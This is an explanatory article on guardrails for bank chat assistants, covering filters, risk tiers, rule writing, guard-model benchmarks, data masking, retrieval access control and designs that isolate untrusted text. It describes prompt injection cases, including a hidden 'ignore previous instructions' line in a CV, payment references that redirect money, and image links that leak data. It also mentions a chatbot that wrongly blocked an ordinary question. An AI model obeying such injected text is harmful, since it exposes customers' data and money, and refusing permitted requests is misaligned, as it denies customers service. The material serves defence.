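# Guardrails for AI systems: limits on inputs and outputs, tests before launch, and ways to pause and roll back

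## What guardrails are and where they act

A guardrail is a control that an organisation puts around an AI model to keep the product built on it within set limits. Most such products run on a large language model, a program that has learned from a vast body of text to produce more text. Banks, shops and delivery firms use these models to answer customers, search documents and, increasingly, carry out small tasks. Because the models can answer questions that nobody foresaw, they can also give unwanted answers, such as an insult or another customer's address. Guardrails restrict what the model receives, check what it produces, limit the actions it can trigger and give staff a way to stop it.

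Some organizations use the word "guardrail" more broadly than others. NVIDIA, the chipmaker that publishes the free toolkit NeMo Guardrails, uses it for ways of controlling what a language model puts out, such as keeping it off politics. Microsoft's documentation for its Foundry platform defines a guardrail as a named collection of controls, each specifying a risk to detect, the points at which to scan for it and the action to take when it is found. The Association of Banks in Singapore's *Handbook on Generative AI Guardrails in Banking* (2025) uses the word most broadly, describing guardrails as "pre-established guidelines and processes that act as a safety net", which covers committees and staff training as well as software.

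### Guardrails and training

Developers try to make a model behave well by training it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers, and further training shifts the model towards the kind they rated highly. In adversarial training, developers attack their own model and then train it to refuse what the attacks asked for. Both methods change the numbers inside the model that determine its output. A guardrail acts on the model's inputs and outputs without changing those numbers. *SEALGuard* (2025), a paper on filtering conversations in Southeast Asian languages, describes runtime guardrails as a protective layer that doesn't require fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a small dataset).

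Training alone does not stop every attack. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, collected developers' own figures for major models released between April 2024 and July 2025. The success rate of attacks had been falling, but attackers given ten tries still got past the safeguards about half the time. They describe a remedy called defence in depth, which combines safeguards in training, filters in the product and monitoring after release, so that one layer may catch what another misses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) records that developers increasingly combine safeguards in this way. Layers help most when they fail for different reasons, since two filters with the same blind spot will miss the same message.

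A deployer, the organisation that puts an AI system into use, often has no part in training the model. A bank, for example, typically buys access to a model that another company made. According to the Association of Banks in Singapore, the makers of such models largely control their design and the data that goes into them, while banks control how they bring in, deploy and use a model. A bought product may not even include settings for adjusting the model's behaviour. David C warned in *Exercise caution when building off LLMs*, a 2023 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that a model can change behind the interface through which a firm reaches it, and that instructions that used to work may then fail.

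Guardrails also differ in whose rules they enforce. A model's maker may train it not to help with weapons, but has no reason to train it on one bank's refund policy. The bank has to enforce that policy itself, in the parts of the system it controls.

### An invented bank assistant

In this hypothetical example, with invented figures, a bank has a chat assistant on its website that holds 100,000 conversations a day. If the bank did nothing, 0.5% of them, or 500 a day, would break one of its rules, and the other 99,500 would be acceptable. An outside company supplies the underlying model, and the bank cannot retrain it.

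The assistant answers questions, reads the customer's account data and can make small refunds. It can make promises the bank never intended, as Air Canada's chatbot did about a fare refund. It can also disclose account data to the wrong person or give refunds to customers who aren't owed them.

### The path of one message

Suppose a customer of this bank writes that a monthly fee has gone out twice, and asks for one of the payments back.

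The message first goes through an input filter, which checks text before it reaches the model. According to NVIDIA's *Guardrails Process*, the filter can reject the message, which ends further processing, or alter it, for example by masking sensitive data. If the customer pasted in a full card number, the filter can blank out the digits and let the complaint through. Another model can also rephrase the message, according to the Association of Banks in Singapore.

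Software then combines the message with the system prompt, the standing instructions that the bank gives the model before any customer writes to it. In it, the bank can tell the model to keep to banking, cite its sources, admit uncertainty and decline certain requests. The model receives these instructions as text, alongside all the other text, and can fail to follow them.

To handle the complaint, the model needs facts that the message does not contain. Retrieval fetches documents or records, in this case the bank's list of fees and the customer's recent transactions, and adds them to the model's input. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* describes checks that filter the fetched passages so that only trusted ones reach the model. The bank can also limit what the retrieval software can fetch. This limit is firmer because the model cannot reveal another customer's balance if it never received it.

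The bank can limit only a few things inside the model itself. It may choose a smaller, more predictable model for a narrow task. It may also be able to set the "temperature", which controls how randomly the model picks each next word. The Association suggests a temperature of zero for summarising documents.

The model now produces a tool call, a request that other software do something. It might first ask for a look-up of the two payments and then for a refund. The bank's payment software moves the money, and the bank can have it check the account, the amount and the reason before it acts. Microsoft offers scanning of the action and data that the model proposes to send to a tool, and of the content that the tool returns. Both were preview features when Microsoft wrote its documentation. A guardrail assigned to an agent (a model set up to use tools) replaces the guardrail on the underlying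 model, so if the bank's new guardrail covers only the customer's messages and the final answers, nothing scans the tool calls.

*Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (2026) places content guardrails at the boundary between the model and the user, and argues for separate controls at the boundary between the model's proposed actions and the business systems that carry them out. Checks on wording cannot replace these controls. The message "Your refund is on its way" can be polite and true even if the money is going to the wrong account, and a check on its wording would not detect the error.

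An output filter then checks the draft answer before the customer sees it. It can block the answer, remove part of it, send it back for another attempt or add a caution. The refund may already have gone out by this point, and blocking the answer will not reverse it.

The log comes last. David C's December 2025 post, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, recommends recording enough to spot suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output and its tool use. Failed tool calls deserve attention because an attacker will probably need several attempts, and the failures may show up before an attack succeeds. A log doesn't stop anything in the conversation it records, but it lets the bank find out what happened and prevent the next case. It also gathers customers' data in one place, so the bank has to limit who may read it.

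### Prompt injection

A prompt injection is text in a message, document or web page that the model wrongly treats as an instruction. David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve them for interview. The model follows that line, even though the recruiter supplied the CV as material to judge.

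This happens because a language model receives commands and data as one run of text and predicts what comes next, and nothing in that process distinguishes the two. Older software can keep them apart, so that a database never executes what a customer types into a form. Developers can label untrusted text or train the model to give it less weight, which lowers the risk. David C doubts that anyone will ever eliminate the risk, and advises firms to limit the damage a misled model can do.

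For the invented bank, the danger arises in the retrieval step, because the assistant reads payment references and anyone who sends a customer money can write one. In 2023, David C imagined a bank's assistant following an instruction hidden in a payment reference and sending the customer's money to an attacker. Vissers and Van hamme (2026) report in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* that their security company found a weakness of this general kind in a real bank's assistant, which exposed customers to phishing. A filter that inspects only the customer's own messages will miss such an attack, because the instruction is in the payment reference.

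### Wrongly blocked and wrongly passed

A false positive is an acceptable request or answer that a filter wrongly blocks. Hogg (2025), in *Virgin Money chatbot tells off customer who typed word ‘virgin’*, reported on a man who asked Virgin Money's chatbot whether he could merge two savings accounts. His question included the bank's name, and the chatbot told him not to use words like that. Virgin Money apologised, removed the chatbot, one of its older ones, and said that a single banned word was not the only cause.

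A false negative is a rule-breaking request or answer that a filter lets through. TechRadar's *A customer managed to get the DPD AI chatbot to swear* describes how the delivery firm's chatbot swore at a customer and wrote a poem about how bad the company was. If DPD had a filter on the chatbot's answers, the swearing was a false negative. DPD blamed an update made the day before.

A filter can easily avoid one of these errors by blocking everything or blocking nothing, but then it makes the other. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) found that, for a model that can produce any finite text, a filter can avoid both errors if and only if the rule is decidable. This means that some algorithm can determine, for every possible text, whether it breaks the rule.

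Half of the proof is immediate, because such an algorithm could itself serve as the filter. The other half starts with a perfect filter and any text. We can search through the possible prompts until one makes the model produce that text, and the search must end because the model can produce every text. Given that prompt and the text, the filter determines whether the text breaks the rule, so the search and the filter together form the algorithm. A ban on listed phrases is decidable, but a ban on false statements is undecidable, even if the statements concern only arithmetic. Every filter for an undecidable rule misclassifies infinitely many texts.

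The theorem gives no error rate, so a filter can misjudge infinitely many strange texts and still be right about nearly everything customers write. Real assistants also cap the length of their answers, and with a cap a perfect filter exists in principle, though it may be too expensive to run. A more useful result applies to software that checks every action before it happens and can block it. Such software can enforce a rule if and only if an algorithm can recognise the forbidden actions. "No refund to anyone else's account" is a rule it can enforce. For rules that depend on meaning, such as "Never mislead a customer", Amer and colleagues recommend specifying a tolerated error rate under stated conditions of use.

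### How the Singapore banks sort guardrails

The Association of Banks in Singapore based its classification on more than thirty uses of AI inside banks, and developed it with ten banks, the country's financial regulator and the consultancy Accenture. The handbook is dated May 2025, but the Association did not post it until March 2026. *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management*, a note by the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia, gives the exact date as 24 March.

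Enterprise-level guardrails apply to every use of AI in an organisation. System-level guardrails apply to a particular system, and the Association divides them into technical guardrails and process guardrails, which are the procedures around the technology. This gives nine approaches, each rated by how hard it is to put in place.

| Approach | Level and kind | What it involves | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
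| Enterprise governance and training | Enterprise | Policies, a register of AI uses, risk ratings, staff training | Moderate |
| Filtering and control | System, technical | Input filters, output filters, standing instructions | Lower |
| Customised model design | System, technical | Fine-tuning, retrieval, choice of a smaller model | Higher |
| Red teaming | System, technical | Deliberate attempts to make the system break its rules | Moderate |
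| Prompt design | System, technical | Examples and constraints written into prompts | Lower |
| Monitoring and validation | System, process | Measurement against set standards, before and after launch | Moderate |
| Human-in-the-loop moderation | System, process | Staff review of outputs, by sample or in full | Moderate |
| User feedback and iterative improvement | System, process | Ways for users to report bad answers | Lower |
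| User transparency and consent | System, process | Notices that an answer came from AI and may be wrong | Lower |

Fine-tuning fits awkwardly in this list because it changes the model itself, so under the narrower definition it counts as training. Many deployers of bought models also cannot do it. MIT Sloan's *4 areas where companies need AI guardrails* supports the enterprise row. It reports that researchers interviewed 48 leaders at 28 organisations and concluded that a separate set of controls for every application is not sustainable.

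The Association of Banks in Singapore sorts filters by how they check text. A rules-based filter searches for specific phrases or content and responds the same way every time. The invented bank could use one to catch card numbers. A model-based filter scores a text for some quality, such as how abusive it is. The Association calls a filter "agentic" when an AI model, often a second language model, checks the text against written criteria and generates a response. The bank might use one to compare each draft answer with its refund policy. A guard model is a separate model that checks whether a request or an answer breaks a rule, either by scoring it or by applying written criteria.

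The handbook has gaps that matter for an assistant of this kind. The working group left data leaks and suppliers' accountability to other committees, and its two case studies cover document summaries and computer code, neither of which involves paying customers. The Association of Banks in Singapore has since added a companion guide on testing whether guardrails work. Its *AI & Data Management* page presents the guide as a complement to guidelines that the regulator issued in October 2026.

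The Association does not expect every system to have all nine. A simple internal tool can manage with a few of the cheaper ones, while a complex system that deals with customers may need the full set. A bank should therefore first assess the risk of the intended use and whether the benefit would justify the cost of the guardrails. If it would not, the Association advises against building the system.

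## Deciding what the system may and may not do

Before building or testing a filter, an organisation has to decide what its AI system is for and what it must never do. The organisation also needs to judge how risky each use is, because that determines how much to spend on controls. Finally, it needs rules precise enough for software and staff to apply in the same way.

### Sorting uses by risk

The Association of Banks in Singapore recommends that banks estimate how likely each harm is and how bad it would be, assign each use of AI to a risk tier, and match the guardrails to the tier. The same technology can fall into different tiers depending on how it is used. Summarising internal documents for everyday office work may carry very little risk, but summaries used in lending decisions or identity checks carry a lot.

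A task's tier depends mostly on four questions: who suffers if the output is wrong, whether the bank can undo the harm, whether customers see the output before staff do, and how much the system does alone. The invented bank should ask these questions about each task separately, because its assistant's tasks differ so much. The table adds one task that only staff would see. Its tiers are illustrative.

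| Task | Who suffers, and can the bank undo it? | What the assistant does alone | Tier | Guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising finished chats for staff | Staff; yes, they can correct the summary | Nothing, as staff read every summary | Low | Standing instructions, training, a way to report errors |
| Explaining fees | Customers; usually, by correcting the answer or paying compensation | Writes to the customer | Medium | The above, plus filters, tests before launch and sample reviews |
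| Reading out account data | Customers; no, a disclosure is permanent | Fetches and shows records | High | The above, plus red teaming and limits on what the software can fetch |
| Making small refunds | Customers and the bank; only if the money is recoverable | Starts a payment | High | The above, plus checks in the payment software and staff approval of unusual cases |

The guardrails required by a high tier can cost more than a use is worth. Suppose the bank wanted the assistant to discuss mortgages, but judged this so risky that an employee must read every answer before it is sent. If 1% of the 100,000 daily conversations concerned mortgages and each took two minutes to read, the bank would need about 33 hours of reading a day, or four full-time employees. Reviewing every conversation this way would take more than 400. If the service is not worth that cost, the Association's rule forbids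 launching it, even with the cheaper guardrails of a lower tier.

### Turning "no investment advice" into a rule

Many banks would put "no investment advice" on their list of what the system may not do, but two employees would apply a rule worded that vaguely in different ways. One might object to an answer that calls government bonds safer than shares, and the other might consider it general knowledge.

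Under US rules, advice and recommendations typically involve a personalised call to buy, sell or hold particular securities, according to *Between the Lines* (Li, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the asset manager BlackRock. *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* (Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues, 2025), from a team at the financial-data company Bloomberg, uses a broader definition that includes rankings of investments, price forecasts and any answer to a buy-or-sell question. One of its examples of a violation is a general recommendation to start with low-cost index funds, which might be allowed under the narrower definition. The law sets the minimum that a bank must forbid, and the bank can forbid more.

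The invented bank could write its rule like this:

> The assistant must not tell a customer to buy, sell or hold an investment, say which investment suits a customer, or predict an investment's price. It may explain how a type of investment works and give published facts about the bank's products. Judge each answer together with the conversation before it.

Under this rule, "This fund charges 0.4% a year" is allowed and "This fund would suit you" is forbidden. The last sentence of the rule determines what a reviewer should look at. Gehrmann and colleagues give the example of an answer that calls a company "great at that", which seems harmless until one reads that the question asked for an accounting firm that would help avoid audits. A rule-breaking question can also receive an acceptable answer. This was true of 45% of the pairs in the test set that Dou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built for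 *FinGuard*, while 3% combined an acceptable question with a rule-breaking answer. A rule about questions alone would block the acceptable answers in the first group and miss the rule-breaking answers in the second.

The rule also needs an action for each kind of case, including the borderline ones.

| The customer writes | Action | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "What is a bond?" | Answer | This explains a type of investment |
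| "Is your five-year bond riskier than your savings account?" | Answer with a warning | The facts are public, but the customer may take the comparison as a recommendation |
| "I'm 62 and can't afford losses. Which fund should I pick?" | Hand to staff | The customer wants to know what suits them, which a qualified adviser can discuss |
| "What would a careful person of 62 buy?" | Hand to staff | This is the same question in the third person |
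| "Will these shares be up by Friday?" | Refuse | The bank does not predict prices |

A disclaimer does not make a forbidden answer acceptable. The benchmark group MLCommons lets a general-purpose model give financial advice if it adds one, but Gehrmann and colleagues point out that this may not satisfy the rules financial firms must follow.

Advice can also build up over several messages. Li and colleagues had a language model write conversations in which each answer looks harmless but the answers together amount to advice. Another model then judged whether each conversation contained advice. With instructions alone, it caught 54% of these cases in five-turn conversations and 42% in ten-turn ones. With labelled examples added to the instructions, it caught 83% and 84%. This is a good reason to include examples in the rule. However, an AI model also supplied the labels used to score the judge,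 so the figures do not measure agreement with a compliance lawyer. They also do not measure how many harmless conversations the judge flagged.

Some of the paper's labels are debatable. In one example of advice that builds up over a conversation, a customer asks general questions about bond yields, risk and diversification. The customer reveals nothing personal and the assistant names no product, so many reviewers would label the conversation education rather than advice.

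### Checking that reviewers agree

The bank can find such disagreements early by having two reviewers judge the same conversations separately. The simplest measure of agreement is the share of decisions that match, but it misleads when violations are rare. Only 0.5% of the invented bank's conversations would break a rule. Two reviewers who each flagged 0.5% of them at random would still agree 99% of the time, because both would pass nearly everything.

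Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance. If *p* is the share of matching decisions and *c* is the share expected by chance, kappa is (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*). Perfect agreement gives 1, and the two random reviewers would get about 0.

Suppose the bank picks 200 conversations about investments, many of them borderline. Both reviewers flag 40, both pass 120, and each flags 20 that the other passes, so they agree on 80%. Each flags 30% of the conversations, so they would agree on 58% by chance (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7). Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52, which is poor for a rule that will determine what customers may read.

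Now suppose that a filter copies the first reviewer exactly. It catches all 60 of the violations that reviewer labeled, but only 40 of the 60 that the second reviewer labeled. Improving the filter cannot settle which figure is right, so a rule on which reviewers disagree cannot be tested until someone decides what it means.

To fix the rule, the reviewers discuss the 40 conversations they disagreed on. The person responsible for the rule decides each one, and the decisions go into the rule as examples. The reviewers then label a new set of conversations. If they still disagree about some type of question, the bank can send questions of that type to staff.

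Specialists disagree too. Three financial experts who labelled 1,050 question-and-answer pairs for Dou and colleagues had an initial agreement of 86.9%. After discussion, they revised 108 labels and discarded 30 pairs they could not settle. A bank can't discard such cases, because its customers will keep sending them. Gehrmann and colleagues used the majority vote of at least three annotators, which yields a label even when the vote is two to one. A bank that uses this method should keep the individual votes, because the splits show where the rule is unclear.

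A written scale can help reviewers grade an answer. *Beyond Knowledge to Agency* (2025) uses one that runs from 0 to 5. An answer scores 2 if it omits key legal warnings or promises "guaranteed returns", and 3 if its warnings are shallow or ambiguous. The bank would still have to decide which scores block an answer and supply examples of a "shallow" warning.

### How general guard models do on financial rules

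A bank can start from an existing list of risks. Gehrmann and colleagues wrote one for investment firms, brokers and the companies that sell them technology, then tested four freely available guard models on it. The last column gives the highest share of unsafe questions that any model flagged, for any reason, when using its maker's own list of risks.

| Risk | What it covers | Best result |
|---|---|---|
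| Confidential disclosure | Private business or personal information | 14% |
| Counterfactual narrative | Claims built on a false premise | 16% |
| Defamation | False statements that damage a reputation | 12% |
| Discrimination | Open bias, or wording with a biased effect | 50% (only 10 examples) |
| Financial services impartiality | Investment advice, or help in finding someone to trade with | 32% |
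| Financial services misconduct | Insider information, market manipulation, bribery | 43% |
| Irrelevance, including non-financial advice | Anything off the topic, such as medical questions | 13% |
| Offensive language | Vulgar or insulting wording | 43% |
| Personally identifiable information | Details that identify a person | 41% |
| Prompt injection and jailbreaking | Attempts to override the system's limits | 17% |
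| Social media headline risk | Violence, weapons, drugs and other embarrassing topics | 46% |

Two further categories leave room for local law and for the particular product.

The test data came from four red-teaming events on systems that answer financial questions. It included 10,400 questions (5,898 unsafe) and 7,340 answers (772 unsafe). Specialists also wrote 649 ordinary business queries that a filter should pass. The team ran each guard model with its maker's list of categories, then again with financial categories added to its instructions. Each cell in the table below shows the result for the maker's list first, then the result for the expanded list.

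| Guard model | Unsafe questions caught | Unsafe answers caught | Ordinary queries wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 7%, 2% | 1%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 22%, 23% | 12%, 13% | 0.2%, 5.2% |
| AEGIS | 17%, 22% | 11%, 12% | 0.5%, 0.8% |
| ShieldGemma | 10%, 35% | 2%, 25% | 0%, 32.8% |

Only ShieldGemma improved much with the longer list, but with that list it flagged a third of the ordinary queries. At that rate, it would block more than 32,000 acceptable conversations a day at the hypothetical bank. Gehrmann and colleagues suspect that training had tied the models to their makers' categories, so that new instructions hardly changed what they flagged.

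These guard models date from 2023 and 2024, but newer products are not always better. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested several on risks drawn from the rules of FINRA, which oversees brokers in the United States. The older Llama Guard 2 caught 79% of violations, while Llama Guard 4 caught 57%, Amazon's Bedrock Guardrail 47% and Microsoft's Azure Content Safety none.

Yekrangi, Chatbri and colleagues (2026), in *A Guardrail Framework for Sensitive Financial Information Protection*, focused only on sensitive financial information. Working at the Bank of New York, they listed ten types, including card data, credit reports and records of suspected money laundering. They gathered 17,495 samples, 15,360 of them written by AI models, and trained a small detector called GARD. It converts each text into 1,536 numbers that represent its meaning. During training, one network generates sets of numbers that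 resemble those of sensitive texts, while another learns to distinguish sensitive texts from harmless ones.

GARD caught 98% of the sensitive samples in a test set of 3,552. Azure Content Safety caught 1% with its default settings and 37% with a list of sensitive categories added, and OpenAI's moderation tool caught 30%. Neither product wrongly flagged anything, but GARD's figures suggest it flagged roughly one in six harmless samples. The comparison favours GARD because it trained on data from the same collection as the test, and because the two products mainly look for things like hate speech and violence. Yekrangi and colleagues call for further tests on real data.

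The invented bank would also need to change their list before using it. The list treats account balances as sensitive, and one of the sample questions to catch is a request for the balance of a fund, but a customer assistant has to answer such questions every day. The bank's rule has to forbid showing a balance to anyone except the account holder, and a filter cannot enforce that from the wording of a question alone.

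A different problem is that technical language can disguise a harmful request. In finance, a "haircut" is a reduction in the value that a lender assigns to an asset, so a request for ways to hide large haircuts is a request for help with deception. For *ExpGuard*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) took 2,646 technical terms from finance, medicine and law and had a language model write harmful and harmless requests around them. They added general conversations, for a total of 58,928 samples, and set aside 2,275 of these for testing. Bank specialists among the researchers checked the AI-assigned labels in the financial part of the test and agreed with them closely (kappa was 0.89 for requests and 0.98 for answers). Nobody with medical or legal expertise checked the rest.

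On financial requests, the ExpGuard model had an F1 score of 94, and WildGuard, a strong general guard model, had 85. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of violations caught with the share of flags that were correct. On answers across all three fields, ExpGuard scored 93, the runner-up, a version of AEGIS, scored 87, and WildGuard scored 77. Retraining ExpGuard without the specialist material cut its score on requests from 93 to 85 but hardly changed its score on answers.

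Both studies also tested the "permissive" version of AEGIS, which scored 28 on Bloomberg's questions and 73 on ExpGuard's financial requests. Bloomberg's list includes investment advice and off-topic questions, whereas ExpGuard's consists mostly of general harms, such as fraud, phrased in financial language. A guard model's published score is therefore a poor predictor of how it will do on a bank's own rules.

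### A ready-made list or one's own

A ready-made list takes little work to adopt, and its maker updates it. It suits rules that most organisations share, such as those on insults and threats. However, the bank has to accept the maker's choices, which can change. Llama Guard 3, for example, replaced its predecessor's list with MLCommons' list. Ready-made lists also contain categories that a bank may not need. Bloomberg's team left out "code interpreter abuse" as irrelevant to its work, but Ryt AI, the retail-banking assistant described in *Banking Done Right* (2025), includes it. Ryt AI's operators update their policies as internal and outside requirements change.

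Writing one's own list takes more work. Dou and colleagues used software to extract prohibited conduct from 3,120 Chinese regulatory documents, and three senior experts organized the result into 11 categories with 35 subcategories. They trained a small guard model on nearly 500,000 examples, and it scored an F1 of 90 on questions and 85 on answers. OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.1, since superseded, scored 74 and 64 with the same list in its instructions. The trained model did best on categories with clear procedural definitions, such as data security, and worst on corruption, where a reviewer has to judge intent.

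Dou and colleagues also adapted the model to ten policy documents from other sources, without any new human labels for training. On 100 test questions, it caught 52 before the adaptation and 88 afterwards, which raised its F1 from 68 to 94. Because every question broke a rule, a filter that blocked everything would have scored 100.

A list also has to change when the rules behind it change. Dou and colleagues warn that theirs reflects Chinese regulation at the time they collected it, and Choi and colleagues expect to update their data as harmful content and attacks change. If the invented bank had 15 rules of its own, with 200 test conversations for each, two reviewers labelling every conversation would make 6,000 decisions. At two minutes per decision, that would take 200 hours. After a change to one rule, relabelling its conversations would take about 13 hours.

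The bank therefore has good reason to borrow a general list of rules for common harms and write its own only for matters such as advice, refunds and account data. It can give those rules to a guard model that takes a written policy as input, or train a guard model on them. Each rule needs a named owner who decides disputed cases and dates every change, so staff can tell which wording an earlier test used.

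## Limiting what the model may see

A bank can enforce some of its rules by controlling what reaches the model. A model can't repeat an account number it never received, or follow an instruction in a payment reference it never read. These limits hold however cleverly someone words a request, but they also remove information the model may need to do its job.

### Personal data

Williams (2026), in *When vibe coding goes wrong*, reported experts' warning that financial advisers who build their own AI tools need guardrails on the data going in, as well as on the data coming out. The simplest such guardrail is to send only the fields that a task needs, and to replace names and account numbers with placeholders. If the invented bank's customer with the double fee is Maria Keller, the software could prepare her case like this:

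| Item | What the bank has | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Maria Keller | NAME-1 |
| Date of birth | 14 March 1961 | Nothing |
| Home address | 8 Mill Lane | Nothing |
| Account number | 40217785 | ACCOUNT-1 |
| Balance | $3,482.10 | Nothing |
| Recent fees | $12 on 1 October, $12 on 2 October | The same, labelled PAYMENT-1 and PAYMENT-2 |
| Message | "It's Maria Keller. You took the fee from 40217785 twice." | "It's NAME-1. You took the fee from ACCOUNT-1 twice." |

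The bank's own servers keep a list that links each placeholder to its real value. The model might answer, "NAME-1, I can see two fees of $12 on ACCOUNT-1, and I have asked for a refund of PAYMENT-2." Before Maria sees this, software replaces each placeholder with its real value. It does the same with the refund request before passing it to the payment software. Each value has to keep the same placeholder throughout the conversation, or the model will mistake one account for two.

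Sometimes the model garbles a placeholder or invents one, such as ACCOUNT-7. The software then finds no match and should hold the answer back. A more serious failure can occur with links. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) describes how an attacker's text can make an assistant put private data into the web address of an image, which sends the data to the attacker as soon as the customer's screen loads the image. If the software restored ACCOUNT-1 inside such an address, the attacker would receive the masked account number. The software should therefore restore values only in ordinary text.

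Masking is easy when the bank already knows what a field contains, because software can replace everything in the name column without recognising a name. In free text, software has to detect the personal details first. Card numbers follow a fixed pattern and end in a check digit, so a simple rule finds most of them, but it misses a number that a customer spells out in words or splits across two messages. Names are harder to find, because a name like Will Price looks like two ordinary words. Searching for names and numbers also misses phrases like "the only dentist in the village", which identifies someone without using either.

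The Bank of New York's detector caught 98% of sensitive samples in tests by Yekrangi and colleagues. At that rate, it would miss 400 cases a day if customers of the invented bank typed personal details in 20,000 conversations a day. False positives do less harm here than in a filter that blocks messages. If the detector mistakes "grace" in "grace period" for a name, the model receives "NAME-2 period" and can probably still answer.

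The main drawback is that the model may need information the bank has withheld. Without a date of birth, the model can't determine whether Maria qualifies for an account for the over-60s. Often the bank's software can check her age and send "over 60: yes" instead of the date.

### Access rights in retrieval

Masking hides Maria's details from the model's supplier, but she is entitled to see them. Other customers' records, which she should not see, need a different control. If a bank lets its retrieval software fetch any record and relies on the instruction "Never reveal another customer's data" in the system prompt, those records can still enter the model's input. The instruction doesn't control access to them, and they stay private only if the model follows it.

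The database should check access before it fetches anything. When Maria logs in, the bank's login system ties the session to her customer number. The model can send a request for "transactions in October", but the request has no field for a customer number. The retrieval software adds the number from the session, and the database returns only the rows with that number. If Maria gets the model to try to look up her neighbour's payments, the database will still return only Maria's own.

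Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, recommend that a furniture shop's chatbot be unable to reach another customer's data for the whole session. For a booking assistant, they advise giving the software exactly the access its user has. In one of their sample attacks, a user requests a table for six and then, as part of the "dietary preferences", a list of the allergies that earlier customers recorded. An assistant limited to that user's access could not retrieve the list.

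This control often fails because the retrieval software has its own login, which opens every record. Security specialists call such a program a confused deputy when someone with few rights tricks it into misusing its greater ones. Document search can also fail because many systems copy documents into a search index, and the copy may lose the original's access settings. Even with the settings intact, software that picks the ten best matches and then removes those meant for staff may leave a customer with none, even when the eleventh would have answered the question. Filtering before the search avoids this.

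The bank also has to keep its permissions accurate. Joint accounts, powers of attorney and company bookkeepers complicate the rule that customers see only their own data. A former spouse who still has access in the database will have it through the assistant too.

Access rights also don't protect against hostile text in records the customer is allowed to see. Maria can read the references on payments she received, but strangers wrote some of them and could have included such text.

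### Why models mix up data and instructions

Telephone networks once had a similar weakness. Switches received their control signals over the same line as the voice, so callers could operate them by whistling the right tone. The problem lasted until AT&T moved these signals to a separate channel, a design that became standard in the 1980s (Schneier, 2024, *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*).

A language model receives the bank's instructions and a stranger's payment reference through the same channel. Labels and training can make it less likely to follow any instructions in the reference, but an attacker only needs to find wording that overcomes these defenses.

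How often attackers succeed depends on the model. *INFUSE* (2026) tested 19 models by hiding instructions in the material they read, and 19.6% of the attacks succeeded on average. The rate was 41.9% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 8.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5, but the share of tasks Claude Haiku 4.5 completed fell from 75% to 53% under attack.

Software can also try to remove injected instructions from a text before the model reads it. In *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), one such tool fully removed 53% to 60% of the injected instructions and damaged legitimate material in 1% to 5% of runs. This helps, but a determined attacker will try more than once and may eventually get through.

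### Designs that isolate untrusted text

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues assume that some attacks will fool the model. They argue that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action, and they describe six designs that apply this principle.

| Design | How it works | What injected text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Nothing through the results, though a hostile message can cause a wrong choice |
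| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its steps before it reads any untrusted text | Change what goes into a step, such as the wording of an email |
| Map-reduce | A model without tools reads each document separately and gives a limited answer, such as yes or no | Make the answer about its own document wrong |
| Dual model | A model without tools reads the text, and a model with tools handles only placeholders for the results | Distort a summary or a draft |
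| Code, then execute | The model writes a program in advance, and software runs it on the untrusted text | Change the data that passes through the program |
| Context minimisation | Software deletes the customer's message once the model has turned it into a request | Influence that request |

Willison proposed the dual-model design in April 2023. Suppose Maria, a landlord, asks the assistant what her tenants wrote in last month's payment references. A "privileged" model, which has tools, receives her question and requests the references. Ordinary software, which Willison calls the controller, fetches the references and stores them as VAR1. The privileged model receives only the name VAR1. When it requests a summary, the controller gives the text to a "quarantined" model without tools and stores that model's summary as VAR2. The privileged model then has the controller show VAR2 to Maria.

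If one reference contains an order to transfer money, the quarantined model may well try to follow it, but only the privileged model can make transfers, and that model never reads the order. The design fails if the controller passes free text from the quarantined model to the privileged one. The controller can safely pass on a choice from a fixed list, provided it checks that the choice is on the list.

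Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". He expected it to make assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and feared that one programming mistake could undo the protection. The quarantined model can still write a harmful summary, such as one with a fraudster's number for Maria to ring. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) confirms this limit with computer-checked proofs. Splitting the model in two prevents injected tool calls, but injected text can still end up in something the plan uses. In one of the paper's examples, the quarantined model copies private notes into an email reply, which the privileged model's plan then sends.

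One remedy is to label data by origin and secrecy and have software check the labels before each action. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's FIDES, which works this way. Anything derived from both trusted and untrusted data counts as untrusted. Once the planning model has read untrusted text, the software refuses actions such as payments. To preserve some flexibility, FIDES can store the text where the planning model can't read it and have a separate, quarantined model answer a narrow question about it. A question such as "Does this email ask for a meeting?" allows only a yes or a no, which gives an attacker little room to influence the planning model.

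### How much usefulness isolation costs

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a set of 97 office, travel, messaging and banking tasks with attacks hidden in the data. 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent, and none succeeded against FIDES with its checks switched on. With no attacks, the ordinary agent completed 98.8% of the banking tasks and FIDES completed 52.5%. The drop was smaller on office tasks, from 75% to 59%.

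Many of the failures were intended, because banking tasks in AgentDojo often ask the agent to read a file and do what it says, and FIDES blocks payments after the agent reads such a file. About 44% of the banking tasks depend on retrieved data in this way, compared with 5% of the office tasks. Paying a bill is a typical example, because the agent has to read the bill to know whom to pay.

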